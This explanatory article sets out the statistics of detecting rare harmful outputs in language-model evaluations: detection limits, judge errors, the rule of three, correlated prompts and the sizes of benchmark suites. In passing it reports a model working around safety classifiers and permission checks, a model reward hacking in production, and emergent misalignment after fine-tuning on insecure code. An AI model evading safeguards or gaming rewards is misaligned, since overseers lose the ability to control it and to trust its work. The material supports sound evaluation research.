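# Detection limits for rare harmful outputs within a large benign background

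## Rare harmful outputs and how evaluations count them

A language model is a program that writes a response, or output, to a text called a prompt. Developers and outside evaluators test these models for harmful outputs, such as instructions for a weapon, encouragement to self-harm, or a false report of work the model never did. Some harmful outputs are very rare. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a published account of its testing, Anthropic reports that the model worked around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. Even at exactly 0.01%, a random set of 3,000 completions has a 74% chance of containing no such case.

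The detection limit of an evaluation is roughly the smallest true rate of harmful outputs that it can reliably detect. It depends on how many outputs someone reads, how often the reader mislabels them, and how unevenly the harmful outputs are spread across prompts. Here, an output is harmful if it meets the evaluation's own written definition of harm. All other outputs form the benign background.

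### Asking the same question again

A model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 the software uses the probabilities unchanged, lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens, and at 0 it always takes the likeliest token (greedy decoding). Because the draw is random at temperatures above 0, two runs on the same prompt can differ at an early token, and one may end in a refusal and the other in compliance.

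*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often a model's response to the same harmful request changes between refusal and compliance. Larsen put 876 harmful requests to each of four small open models 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Some of this is measurement noise, because the label changed for 5% to 12% of requests even at temperature 0, which Larsen attributes to hardware rounding differences and inconsistent labelling. Instability also varied by topic. About nine in ten requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the self-harm requests, so much of the instability concerns material whose harmfulness is debatable.

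Twenty tries per prompt are far too few to reveal a rare response. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 responses at temperature 1 to each of 313 plainly harmful requests, with no attempt to trick the model. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models by this count, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. However, these counts depend heavily on the automatic labels. If a labeller wrongly flagged one benign response in 10,000, those errors alone would make about 63% of the requests appear to have received a harmful response.

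### Why one in a million can matter

By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If one response in a million were harmful, that traffic would produce more than 2,500 harmful responses a day. The volume has probably grown since. OpenAI passed a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

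*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts the size of evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries. If one response in a million is harmful, a random set of 1,000 responses has about a one in a thousand chance of containing a harmful one.

Angell and colleagues give a smaller version of the calculation, in which a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, yield one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, although their footnote treats an average of one as a guarantee of one. Whether such a rate is tolerable depends on the harm, since a service could accept 2,500 rude replies a day, while one working recipe for a pathogen might be too many.

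### From prompts to a rate

The harmful-request test in Anthropic's system card is an example of an ordinary evaluation. Anthropic collected single-message requests that were harmful or clearly broke its usage policy, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. It ran the model on these requests both without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places before the conversation) and with the one used on claude.ai, its consumer site. It then graded each response on whether the model had helped with the requested harm, and calculated a rate from the counts.

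Graders judged 94.67% of responses harmless without a system prompt and 99.53% harmless with the claude.ai instructions. They flagged the remaining 5.33% and 0.47%, an elevenfold difference for the same underlying model.

The grading was deliberately strict. In one case the model declined to name a dose for injecting a drug, then described in detail how to inject more safely. Many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use, but the graders flagged them for the procedural detail. A different definition of harm would have produced a different count from the same responses.

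Let N be the number of outputs judged, and let the prevalence θ be the true share of harmful outputs in the population they came from. The judge, which labels each output as harmful or benign, can be a person, a classifier or another language model. Judges make mistakes, so we also define recall, h, as the probability that the judge flags an output that is actually harmful, and the false positive rate, f, as the probability that it flags one that is actually benign.

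Take an invented evaluation with N = 10,000, in which 20 outputs are truly harmful:

| | Truly harmful | Truly benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 50 | 68 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,930 | 9,932 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The harmful share of this set is 0.2%. Recall is 18/20, or 90%, and the false positive rate is 50/9,980, or about 0.5%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, here 18/68, or 26%. Unlike h and f, precision depends on both the judge and how common harm is. If 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs were harmful, the same judge would produce 1,800 correct flags and about 40 false ones, and precision would be 98%.

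An evaluator who relies on the judge alone sees only the right-hand column, which shows 68 flags out of 10,000 outputs. That is 0.68%, more than three times the true rate. To fill in the inner cells, someone has to review the outputs again more carefully, including some that the judge did not flag.

Judges make mistakes in practice. Larsen had two language models label the same responses, and they agreed 89.1% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect). If every response has one right label, at least one judge was wrong on the 10.9% of responses where they disagreed.

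### Three shares that are easy to confuse

Prevalence describes a whole population of responses. The elicitation probability, a term from Jones and colleagues, describes a single prompt: it is the probability that a response sampled on that prompt shows the behaviour in question. Writing p(x) for the elicitation probability of prompt x, and supposing one response per prompt, the two are linked by an average over the prompts that people send:

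θ = E[p(x)]

The average, θ, doesn't show how harm is distributed across prompts. It is one in 10,000 if one prompt in 1,000 yields harm a tenth of the time and the rest never do, and it is the same if every prompt yields harm once in 10,000 samples. Small changes in wording can also change p(x) greatly. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, responds harmfully about once in a million samples when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They had another model reword the question 25 times, and the estimate for the worst rewording was 19%.

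The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of prompts for which at least one of 10,000 responses was harmful. It is not a prevalence or an elicitation probability, and it can be high even when nearly all the responses are refusals.

Developers often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The contamination share, ρ, is the share of those examples that are harmful. Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, show that ρ is a poor predictor of θ.

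Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary helpful conversations and code with hidden security flaws, then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code. With mixtures of up to 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned. But when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the training examples, a mixture with only 20% insecure code led to misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. The amount of harm the evaluation detected therefore depended heavily on the prompts.

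The misalignment rate also depends on which harmful examples are in the training data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5% of the harmful data led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while training on a different 5% led to only 20%.

### Finding, showing and estimating

If the question is whether a model can ever be persuaded to explain a nerve agent, an evaluator needs only one example and can choose prompts however she likes to find it. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) works this way. An automated attacker gets n attempts at a jailbreak, a prompt or conversation designed to get past the model's refusals, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n. More attempts can lower the score but not raise it. The result depends on the attacker and the number of attempts, and it does not measure how often the model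 gives unsafe assistance in ordinary use.

A claim that the rate is above zero applies to a stated population, such as all of a service's responses in one week. A harmful output does not support the claim if producing it took an attack that no user would send. A flag alone does not support it either, because the judge in the table would flag about 50 of 10,000 outputs even if none were harmful. The evaluator must either confirm by closer reading that a flagged output from that population is harmful, or show that there are more flags than the judge's mistakes would explain.

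Estimating the rate of harmful outputs requires a sample that represents the population and contains enough harmful outputs to give a stable figure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, drew user messages uniformly from real ChatGPT conversations for this purpose. They report that in production, GPT-5.4 engaged in "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (roughly, satisfying the measure of success without doing what its designers meant), at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 responses. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 responses contains no cases about 70% of the time.

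Hard prompts expose failures quickly and help show whether a new model improves on an old one, but without some correction they can't be used to estimate how often users will encounter a failure. OpenAI, for example, built its main safety benchmark for GPT-6 Astra around conversations that its existing models were handling badly, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

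### What a rate belongs to

A harm rate is specific to a combination of model, prompt distribution, sampling setting and definition of harm, and it may change if any of these changes. The Claude and GPT-4o results show how much changing only the system prompt can shift the rate.

In Larsen's sampling experiments, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1 (3.0%), although higher temperatures might be expected to produce more harm because responses vary more. He suspects that the responses had become less coherent, so fewer of them engaged with the request at all.

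The definition of a harmful output includes the judge and its cut-off. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. A cut-off of 0.5 would have given equal or higher rates. Williams and colleagues state that their reported rates come from a fixed grading procedure that may be imperfect.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports how its rate was measured. The experimenters sampled at temperature 1.0 from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability, and cut responses off at 512 tokens. They took 50 responses per question, 400 per condition, and defined the rate as the share of responses that met both of two score thresholds. With 400 responses, the smallest nonzero rate the test can return is 1 in 400, or 0.25%.

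Even a fully specified rate does not show what kind of harm it counts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models with the same misalignment rate may misbehave in entirely different ways. Results can also be hard to compare over time. OpenAI cautions that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets have changed.

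## What a detection limit is

To show that some outputs are harmful using only the judge's labels, an evaluator needs more flags than the judge's mistakes would explain. Radiochemists have long studied how large such an excess must be. A radiation counter registers some counts even with no sample present, so a weak sample adds only slightly to that background.

In 1968 Lloyd Currie, a radiochemist at the US National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST), applied eight published definitions of "detection limit" to the same measurement, a ten-minute count of a radioactive source. The largest resulting limit was nearly 1,000 times the smallest, according to NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, an account of his paper of the same name. Researchers had used the same terms for the amount a method can detect and the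 amount it can measure accurately, and some common ways of calculating the limit had no sound statistical basis.

### Threshold, limit and precision

Currie replaced the single term with three levels. To apply them to an evaluation, let B be the average number of outputs the judge would flag if none were harmful. Any flags beyond B are extra flags.

The decision threshold, which Currie called the critical level, is the number of extra flags above which the evaluator declares that harm is present. She sets it by choosing the false-alarm risk α, the probability of declaring harm when there is none. If α is 5%, about one harmless model in twenty would fail the test.

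The detection limit is the smallest true (not observed) excess that would push the count over the threshold with a stated high probability. The remaining probability, β, is the risk of a miss. *Nomenclature in evaluation of analytical methods including detection and quantification capabilities* (Currie, 1995), which gives the recommendations of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, sets the risks of a false alarm and a miss at 5% each by default.

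The quantification limit is the true level at which an estimate reaches a stated precision, by default a standard deviation equal to 10% of that level. It does not depend on α or β.

So α sets the threshold, and the threshold and β together set the detection limit. To get fewer false alarms, an evaluator has to raise the threshold. She will then miss more cases at any given harm rate, so her detection limit rises too.

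The threshold and the limit also have different uses. Under ISO's *Determination of the characteristic limits* (2025), the current international standard for radiation measurements, a laboratory uses the threshold to decide whether an effect is present and the detection limit to decide whether a procedure is good enough for its purpose. It can therefore work out the limit before it measures anything. The ISO standard rests on Bayesian statistics, while Currie's definitions rest on how often errors would occur over many repetitions, but both distinguish the two levels. The distinction is evidently easy to misstate, because the changes listed in the December 2025 edition include a correction to the definitions of both terms.

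Confusing the detection limit with the cut-off for individual results can cause a method to miss what it is supposed to detect. Currie describes an older convention that put the "limit of detection" at three standard deviations of the background. Chemists meant it as a measure of what a method could detect, but then also used it as the cut-off for individual results. That gives a false-alarm risk of only about 0.15%, but a sample whose true level is exactly at the supposed limit is missed half the time, because its measured value is as likely to fall below the cut-off as above it.

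### Deriving the limit when B is known

Suppose the evaluator knows the judge's false positive rate exactly, and therefore knows B. If flags are rare and independent of each other, their number approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of such events. Its variance equals its mean, so with no harmful outputs the count has mean B and standard deviation √B. When B is large, the Poisson distribution is close to a normal distribution, in which 5% of the probability lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. This gives the threshold:

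threshold = 1.645√B extra flags

Now suppose that harmful outputs add D flags on average. The count has mean B + D and standard deviation √(B + D). For a miss risk of 5%, the threshold must sit 1.645 of these slightly larger standard deviations below the new mean:

D − 1.645√(B + D) = 1.645√B

Move the √B term to the left and the other root to the right, then square both sides:

D² − 3.29√B × D + 2.71B = 2.71B + 2.71D

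The 2.71B terms cancel. Dividing by D leaves the detection limit:

D = 2.71 + 3.29√B extra flags

The 3.29 is twice 1.645, once for each kind of error, so for large B the limit is about double the threshold. The 2.71 is 1.645 squared, and it appears because the number of flags on harmful outputs also varies between samples.

The derivation depends heavily on the assumption that B is known. *The detection of signals buried in noise* (2013) calls this assumption crucial, and *Classical and Bayesian statistical methods for low-level metrology* (2024) points out that authors often make it without saying so. If an evaluator instead measures B on an equally large benign set, the detection limit is roughly √2 times higher.

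### From flags to a prevalence

With N outputs and a false positive rate f, the expected number of false flags is B = fN. A prevalence θ adds about hθN true flags, where h is the judge's recall. Dividing the limit in flags by hN turns it into a prevalence:

θ at the limit = (2.71 + 3.29√(fN)) / (hN)

(A harmful output cannot produce a false flag, so the exact divisor is (h − f)N. The difference is negligible when f is small.)

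Take N = 100,000, f = 0.1% and h = 0.9. The judge produces B = 100 false flags on average. The threshold is 1.645 × √100, or 16.45 extra flags, so the evaluator declares harm if she counts 117 or more flags in total. The detection limit is 2.71 + 32.9, or about 36 extra flags. Dividing this by hN = 90,000 gives a prevalence of about 4 in 10,000.

At that prevalence, the set contains about 40 harmful outputs, of which the judge flags 36 and misses four. About 100 of the 136 flags are still false, so precision is only about 26%, but the evaluator can say with some confidence that harm is present.

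She also can't estimate precisely how common the harm is. At the detection limit, the standard deviation of her estimate is about a third of the estimate, so she couldn't reliably tell 3 in 10,000 from 5 in 10,000. The standard deviation falls to 10% of the estimate at about 162 extra flags (the solution of D = 10√(B + D)), or 18 harmful outputs in 10,000. This level, the quantification limit, is more than four times the detection limit.

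The choice of α, the false-alarm risk, matters less here. Cutting it from 5% to 1% raises the threshold from 16 extra flags to 23 and the detection limit from 36 to 43, or 4.8 in 10,000.

Overestimating recall makes the detection limit look lower than it is. If the judge in the example actually catches 60% of harmful outputs rather than 90%, the limit is about 6 in 10,000. *Detection and Quantification Capabilities* (2015), a chapter from a US Environmental Protection Agency manual for radiation laboratories, gives the equivalent warning about a detector's sensitivity.

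Radiation detection offers a precedent for using a classifier's mistakes as the background. Xie and Cheng (2025), in *Multimodal learning enables instant ionizing radiation alerts on unmodified mobile phones*, trained a neural network to detect the specks that radiation leaves in phone video. On ordinary surfaces in ordinary light, it wrongly flags about 0.2% of video segments. A six-second clip contains 15,960 segments, so they expect about 30 false detections per clip. Allowing for uncertainty in that background and accepting a 10% false-alarm risk, they set the threshold at about 40 detections in total.

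They then convert those 40 detections into a radiation dose as if all were real, although they estimate that about 30 would be false. Their formula for the detection limit gives about 20 real detections. An evaluator could make the same mistake by dividing all 117 flags by hN, when only the excess over B is evidence of harm.

### When false flags are few

If the judge never flags a benign output, B and the threshold are both zero, and a single flag is enough to declare harm. The formula gives a detection limit of 2.71 flags, which is slightly too low because a normal curve fits such small counts badly. The Poisson distribution gives the exact limit. If harmful outputs produce D flags on average, the chance of seeing none is e^(−D), which falls to 5% at D = 3.00 (the origin of the "rule of three"). With 100,000 outputs and 90% recall, the limit is 3.00/90,000, or 3.3 in 100,000, about 12 times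 lower than with 100 false flags.

Small, nonzero values of B cause more trouble. If the evaluator expects 0.22 false flags, the normal formula puts the cut-off at 0.22 + 1.645√0.22, or 0.99 flags, so one flag counts as a detection. But at that rate, the judge produces at least one false flag in about 20% of harmless sets, four times the intended risk.

EPA's exact cut-offs for a known background require two flags at B = 0.22. One flag is enough only if B is below about 0.051. For a set of 100,000 outputs, that means a false positive rate below about 5 in 10 million. At the example's rate of 0.1%, the set could hold at most about 51 outputs.

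The normal formula works well once B is larger. EPA accepts a version of it above about 20 expected counts. In the worked example, the exact calculation raises the cut-off from 117 flags to 118 and the detection limit from 35.6 extra flags to 36.4. *Ultra-trace analysis of U and Th in organic liquid scintillators* (2025) uses Currie's normal formula for traces of uranium and thorium where the background is high enough, and a more general formula where it is not.

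Neither version accounts for flags that occur in clusters, for example because one odd prompt causes a false flag on every response sampled from it. The count then varies more than a Poisson count would, so the true limit is higher than the calculated one.

### How the limit falls as N grows

The limit is easier to understand as a sum of two terms:

θ at the limit = 2.71/(hN) + 3.29√f/(h√N)

The first term falls as 1/N and the second as 1/√N. They are equal when B is about 0.7, so the second term becomes larger at around the point where the evaluator expects one false flag.

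The table uses exact Poisson counts for the same judge, with 90% recall. The last two columns give the detection limit in harmful outputs per 100,000.

| Outputs judged | Expected false flags at f = 0.1% | Flags needed to declare harm | Limit at f = 0.1% | Limit at f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 750 | 333 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 16 | 146 | 33 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 118 | 40 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,053 | 12 | 0.33 |

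When there are no false flags, checking ten times as many outputs makes the detection limit ten times lower, because the evaluator only needs enough outputs that at least one harmful one will probably appear and be flagged.

When the judge makes false flags, the table's last tenfold increase in outputs lowers the limit by a factor of only 3.4. A larger set contains proportionally more harmful outputs, but it also produces more false flags, and the random variation in their number grows as √N. To lower the limit from 4 in 10,000 to 4 in 100,000 with this judge, the evaluator would need nearly 9 million outputs. With a judge that made no false flags, going from 100,000 outputs to 1 million would lower the limit tenfold.

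The false flags slightly more than double the limit in the small evaluation of 1,000 outputs, but raise it 36-fold at a million outputs. Reading more outputs therefore improves a small evaluation but does little for a large one whose judge makes mistakes.

### Harm below the limit

A test can detect harm that occurs at a rate below the detection limit, but not reliably. In the example with 100,000 outputs, the limit is 4 in 10,000. If the true rate is 2 in 10,000, the count still reaches 118 about half the time, and at 1 in 10,000 it does so about one time in five. Even if one evaluator detects harm at these rates, another who repeats the test may not.

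Suppose she counts 125 flags. The excess is 25, which corresponds to an estimated prevalence of 2.8 in 10,000. Because 125 is above the threshold, she should conclude that harm is present, even though the estimate is below the detection limit. EPA stresses that a laboratory should never compare a result with the detection limit to decide whether it has detected something.

A single confirmed case proves that the model can produce harmful outputs, even when they are too rare to detect by counting flags. Suppose the true rate is one in 100,000, so the set contains one harmful output on average. That adds about one flag to a hundred false ones, and we can learn almost nothing from the count. But someone who carefully reads all of the roughly 101 flagged outputs has about a 59% chance of finding a harmful one. If she makes no mistakes, her reading removes the false flags and lowers the limit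 to 3.3 in 100,000, as shown in the last column.

### What a clean result means

Now suppose the judge flags 105 outputs. This is below the threshold, so the evaluator does not declare harm. But some outputs could still be harmful. If their true rate were 1 in 10,000, the count would fall below the threshold about four times in five. Currie makes the general point that failing to detect a substance does not prove its absence, since the test may have lacked the power to find it.

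A clean result is evidence against a true prevalence of 4 in 10,000 or more, because the evaluator would have had at most a 5% chance of missing a prevalence that high. Once she has the count, she can calculate a more specific bound. With 105 flags and 100 expected false ones, a one-sided 95% upper bound on the prevalence is about 2.6 in 10,000. With 115 flags, which is also a clean result, the bound would be higher. The detection limit is the same in both cases because it describes the procedure, not the result of one test.

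For this reason EPA advises laboratories to report the estimate and its uncertainty, even when the estimate is negative, instead of reporting the result as "less than" the detection limit. Negative estimates are common when there is little or no harm. If the judge happens to flag 92 outputs, the excess is −8 and the estimated prevalence is about −0.9 in 10,000. No model has a negative harm rate, but an evaluator who replaces negative estimates with zero and then averages many evaluations will find harm on average even in models that produce none.

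## The limit set by the number of outputs read

Even with a perfect judge, an evaluation can miss rare harm because the outputs it covers may not include any. Suppose recall is 1 and the false positive rate is 0. Then only N, the number of outputs read, limits what the evaluator can detect.

If a share θ of all outputs is harmful, a randomly drawn output is benign with probability 1 − θ. For N independent draws, these probabilities multiply:

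chance of a clean result = (1 − θ)^N

If 1% of outputs are harmful, a set of 100 contains one harmful output on average, but 36.6% of such sets contain none. Graves (2025), an applied statistician, uses the same numbers to explain why small drug trials miss side effects.

### The rule of three

After a clean result, the evaluator wants to know how high the rate could still be. She can look for the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance. Taking logarithms of (1 − θ)^N = 0.05 gives

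N × ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

When θ is small, ln(1 − θ) is very close to −θ, so the upper bound is about 3/N. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this rule of three to doctors in the 1983 JAMA article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and recommended it for N above 30.

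The 95% means that a clean result has less than a 5% chance of occurring if the true rate is above the bound. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that monitoring of the model's internal use found "no instances of sandbagging, malicious actions, or oversight evasion". (Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test.) How much this rules out depends on N, the number of outputs read. With a perfect monitor, 10,000 independent clean completions would put the upper bound on the rate of such behavior at 3 in 10,000, and 10 million would put it at 3 in 10 million.

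### Exact and Jeffreys bounds

The rule of three approximates the exact (Clopper-Pearson) binomial bound, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/N) when no harmful outputs are found among the N read. The table compares it with two alternatives.

| Clean outputs | Rule of three | Exact, one-sided 95% | Exact, two-sided 95% | Jeffreys, one-sided 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.00% | 2.95% | 3.62% | 1.90% |
| 520 | 0.577% | 0.574% | 0.707% | 0.369% |
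| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.0030% | 0.0037% | 0.0019% |

The two-sided version allows a 2.5% risk of error at each end, so its upper bound is about 3.7/N. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use this version at 99% confidence, where the bound is about 5.3/N. They sampled one model repeatedly on a single prompt. At temperature 0.7 they saw no harmful responses, so the lower bound stayed at zero. At temperature 1.0 they saw four, and the bounds jumped as they appeared. Both intervals apply only to that prompt.

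The Jeffreys bound is Bayesian and starts from a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible rates, that gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1. After N clean outputs, 95% of the updated belief lies below about 1.92/N, which is roughly a third lower than the exact bound for the same data. If a model's true rate were exactly at the Jeffreys bound, all N outputs would be clean about 15% of the time.

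Another common prior gives equal weight to every rate. With 100 clean outputs, it puts the bound at 2.9% instead of 1.9%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting results, and recommends using a prior that includes what is already known. That seems sensible for a developer's own decisions, for example when it has data on an earlier version of the model. For a public safety claim, the exact bound is probably better, because readers don't have to accept the developer's prior.

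According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several bounds can give a result that is higher than necessary. Suppose an evaluator reads 1,000 outputs in each of ten harm categories and finds none that are harmful. The bound for each category is 0.3%, so the average of the ten bounds is also 0.3%. But the evaluator has read 10,000 outputs in total, so the bound on the average rate is only 0.03%.

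### When prompts resemble each other

All these bounds assume that the outputs are independent. If an evaluator writes 25 versions of each of 20 requests, she has 500 prompts, but a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse many of the others. Refusals of all 500 prompts are therefore weaker evidence than refusals of 500 unrelated requests.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. Suppose the outputs come in groups of m, and let c be the correlation between the results within a group. The variance of the estimated rate is then 1 + (m − 1)c times what it would be with independent outputs. Dividing N by this factor gives the effective sample size:

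effective N = N / (1 + (m − 1)c)

Every output counts in full when c is 0, and each group counts as a single output when c is 1. Responses sampled from one prompt are worth at most 1/c independent responses, no matter how many the evaluator samples. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives this limit for repeated sampling.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when language models name individuals, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers provided only as much information as 407 independent ones. Collecting ten times as many answers to the same prompts would have raised this number to about 459.

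The loss in effective sample size can be much larger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, derives about 45 questions from each of its rules. The correlation between questions from the same rule averaged about 0.9, which cut the effective number of questions by a factor of about 40, to about 130.

Neither project measured harm, but prompts for harm evaluations are often very similar to one another too. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared the prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of the prompts had a near-duplicate in the set. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems.

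However, similarly worded prompts can produce different responses, so to find c an evaluator has to measure how the model's responses vary rather than rely on the text of the prompts alone.

She also can't put the effective N into the rule of three, because the design effect corrects a variance, not the chance of seeing zero cases. A beta-binomial model handles zeros directly by giving each group its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution, though rates can be far more uneven than this. For the 500 prompts above, with c = 0.1, the beta-binomial upper bound after a clean result is 1.2%. If the prompts were independent, it would be 0.6%. Putting the effective N of 147 into the rule of three gives 3/147, or 2.0%, which overcorrects.

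Repeated responses to the same prompt count as independent draws if the evaluator only wants to know the average rate on her own fixed prompts, and the ordinary bound then holds. The correlation between those responses matters when she wants to generalise to prompts she hasn't tested.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, and on four of them the model gave at least one response that counted as more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompts are independent, the 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in total, so the four prompts could account for 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of those sampled.

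### How far a clean result should change a belief

An upper bound shows how high the rate could be. Kaur also asks how strongly a clean result favours one candidate rate over another. Let θ₁ be a worrying harm rate and gθ₁ an acceptable one, where g is between 0 and 1. She mostly sets g to 0.5, because a halved harm rate is the most common claim in safety reports.

The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the worrying rate divided by its probability under the acceptable one:

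Λ₀ = [(1 − θ₁) / (1 − gθ₁)]^N

After a clean result, an evaluator can update the odds of the worrying rate by multiplying the prior odds by a ratio: the probability of a clean result at the worrying rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, this ratio is 0.77. An evaluator who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44% chance.

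Now suppose she wants a clean result to multiply the odds by τ or less, for example 0.1 for a tenfold reduction. For small rates, ln Λ₀ is about −Nθ₁(1 − g), so she needs

N ≥ −ln τ / (θ₁(1 − g))

If she can afford at most N_max outputs, the same formula gives the lowest worrying rate against which a clean result can provide that much evidence:

minimum certifiable rate ≈ −ln τ / (N_max(1 − g))

Kaur states in two theorems that a feasible number of independent outputs can be enough above the minimum rate but not below it. If at most 100,000 outputs can be read and the odds only need to halve, the minimum rate is about 1.4 in 100,000.

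The table gives her sample sizes for g = 0.5.

| What a clean result must achieve | θ₁ = 1% | θ₁ = 0.1% | θ₁ = 0.01% | θ₁ = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the worrying rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Have at most a 5% chance at that rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

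The second row is the rule of three again. Kaur uses "false certification" to mean the chance that a model with a worrying rate of harmful outputs produces a clean result. With 299 prompts, that chance is below 5% for a rate of 1%. But a model with half that rate would produce a clean result only about 22% of the time, so the result doesn't separate the two very well. An evaluator who began with even odds between the two rates would still have to give the 1% rate an 18% chance after a clean result.

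A regulator can choose τ by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose the regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and begins with even odds. Release becomes the better choice once the odds of the worrying rate fall to 1 in 100, which takes 915 clean outputs if that rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

The budget of 100,000 is an assumption, and others have exceeded it. Angell and colleagues sampled about 3.1 million responses per model. If those were independent draws from the population of interest, the boundary would fall to about 4 in 10 million. But they came from only 313 requests, so they provide much less evidence about other requests.

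### When one harmful output outweighs a clean result

Suppose exactly one of the N outputs is harmful. The likelihood ratio is then

Λ₁ = (1/g) × [(1 − θ₁) / (1 − gθ₁)]^(N − 1)

The harmful output favours the worrying rate by a factor of 1/g, while the other N − 1 outputs favour the acceptable one. In the example with 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, finding one harmful output raises the odds of the worrying rate by a factor of 1.54, and finding none lowers them by a factor of 1.30, so one harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean result.

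The two are equally strong when

θ₁ ≈ ln(1/g) / (2N(1 − g))

For g = 0.5, this crossing point is 0.13% with 520 prompts and about 7 in a million with 100,000. Below it, a single harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean result. As the rates fall further, the ratio for a clean result approaches 1, which means no evidence, while the ratio for one harmful output approaches 1/g = 2.

Kaur concludes that above the crossing point, finding no harmful outputs is stronger evidence than finding one. The two results favour opposite conclusions only up to twice the crossing point, or 0.27% in this example. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, the evaluator would expect 5.2 or 2.6 harmful outputs from 520 prompts, so finding only one favours the lower rate by a factor of 6.8, and finding none favours it by a factor of 13.7. Kaur notes this change of direction, but her comparison at 1% is still between two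 results that both favour the safer model.

One confirmed example is enough to show that a model can produce a certain harmful output. Finding no examples is almost no evidence that it can't, because a model that produces the output very rarely would usually have none among the outputs read.

### Eight evaluation suites

Kaur then worked out what eight widely used evaluation suites could establish. She used only the number of prompts in each suite and assumed the same harm rates for all of them. Her audit therefore assesses whether the suites are large enough, but not how good their prompts are.

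The table applies (1 − θ)^N to five of the suites, treating prompts as independent.

| Suite | Prompts | Chance of a clean result at 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% | Upper bound after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% | 1.19% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% | 0.57% |
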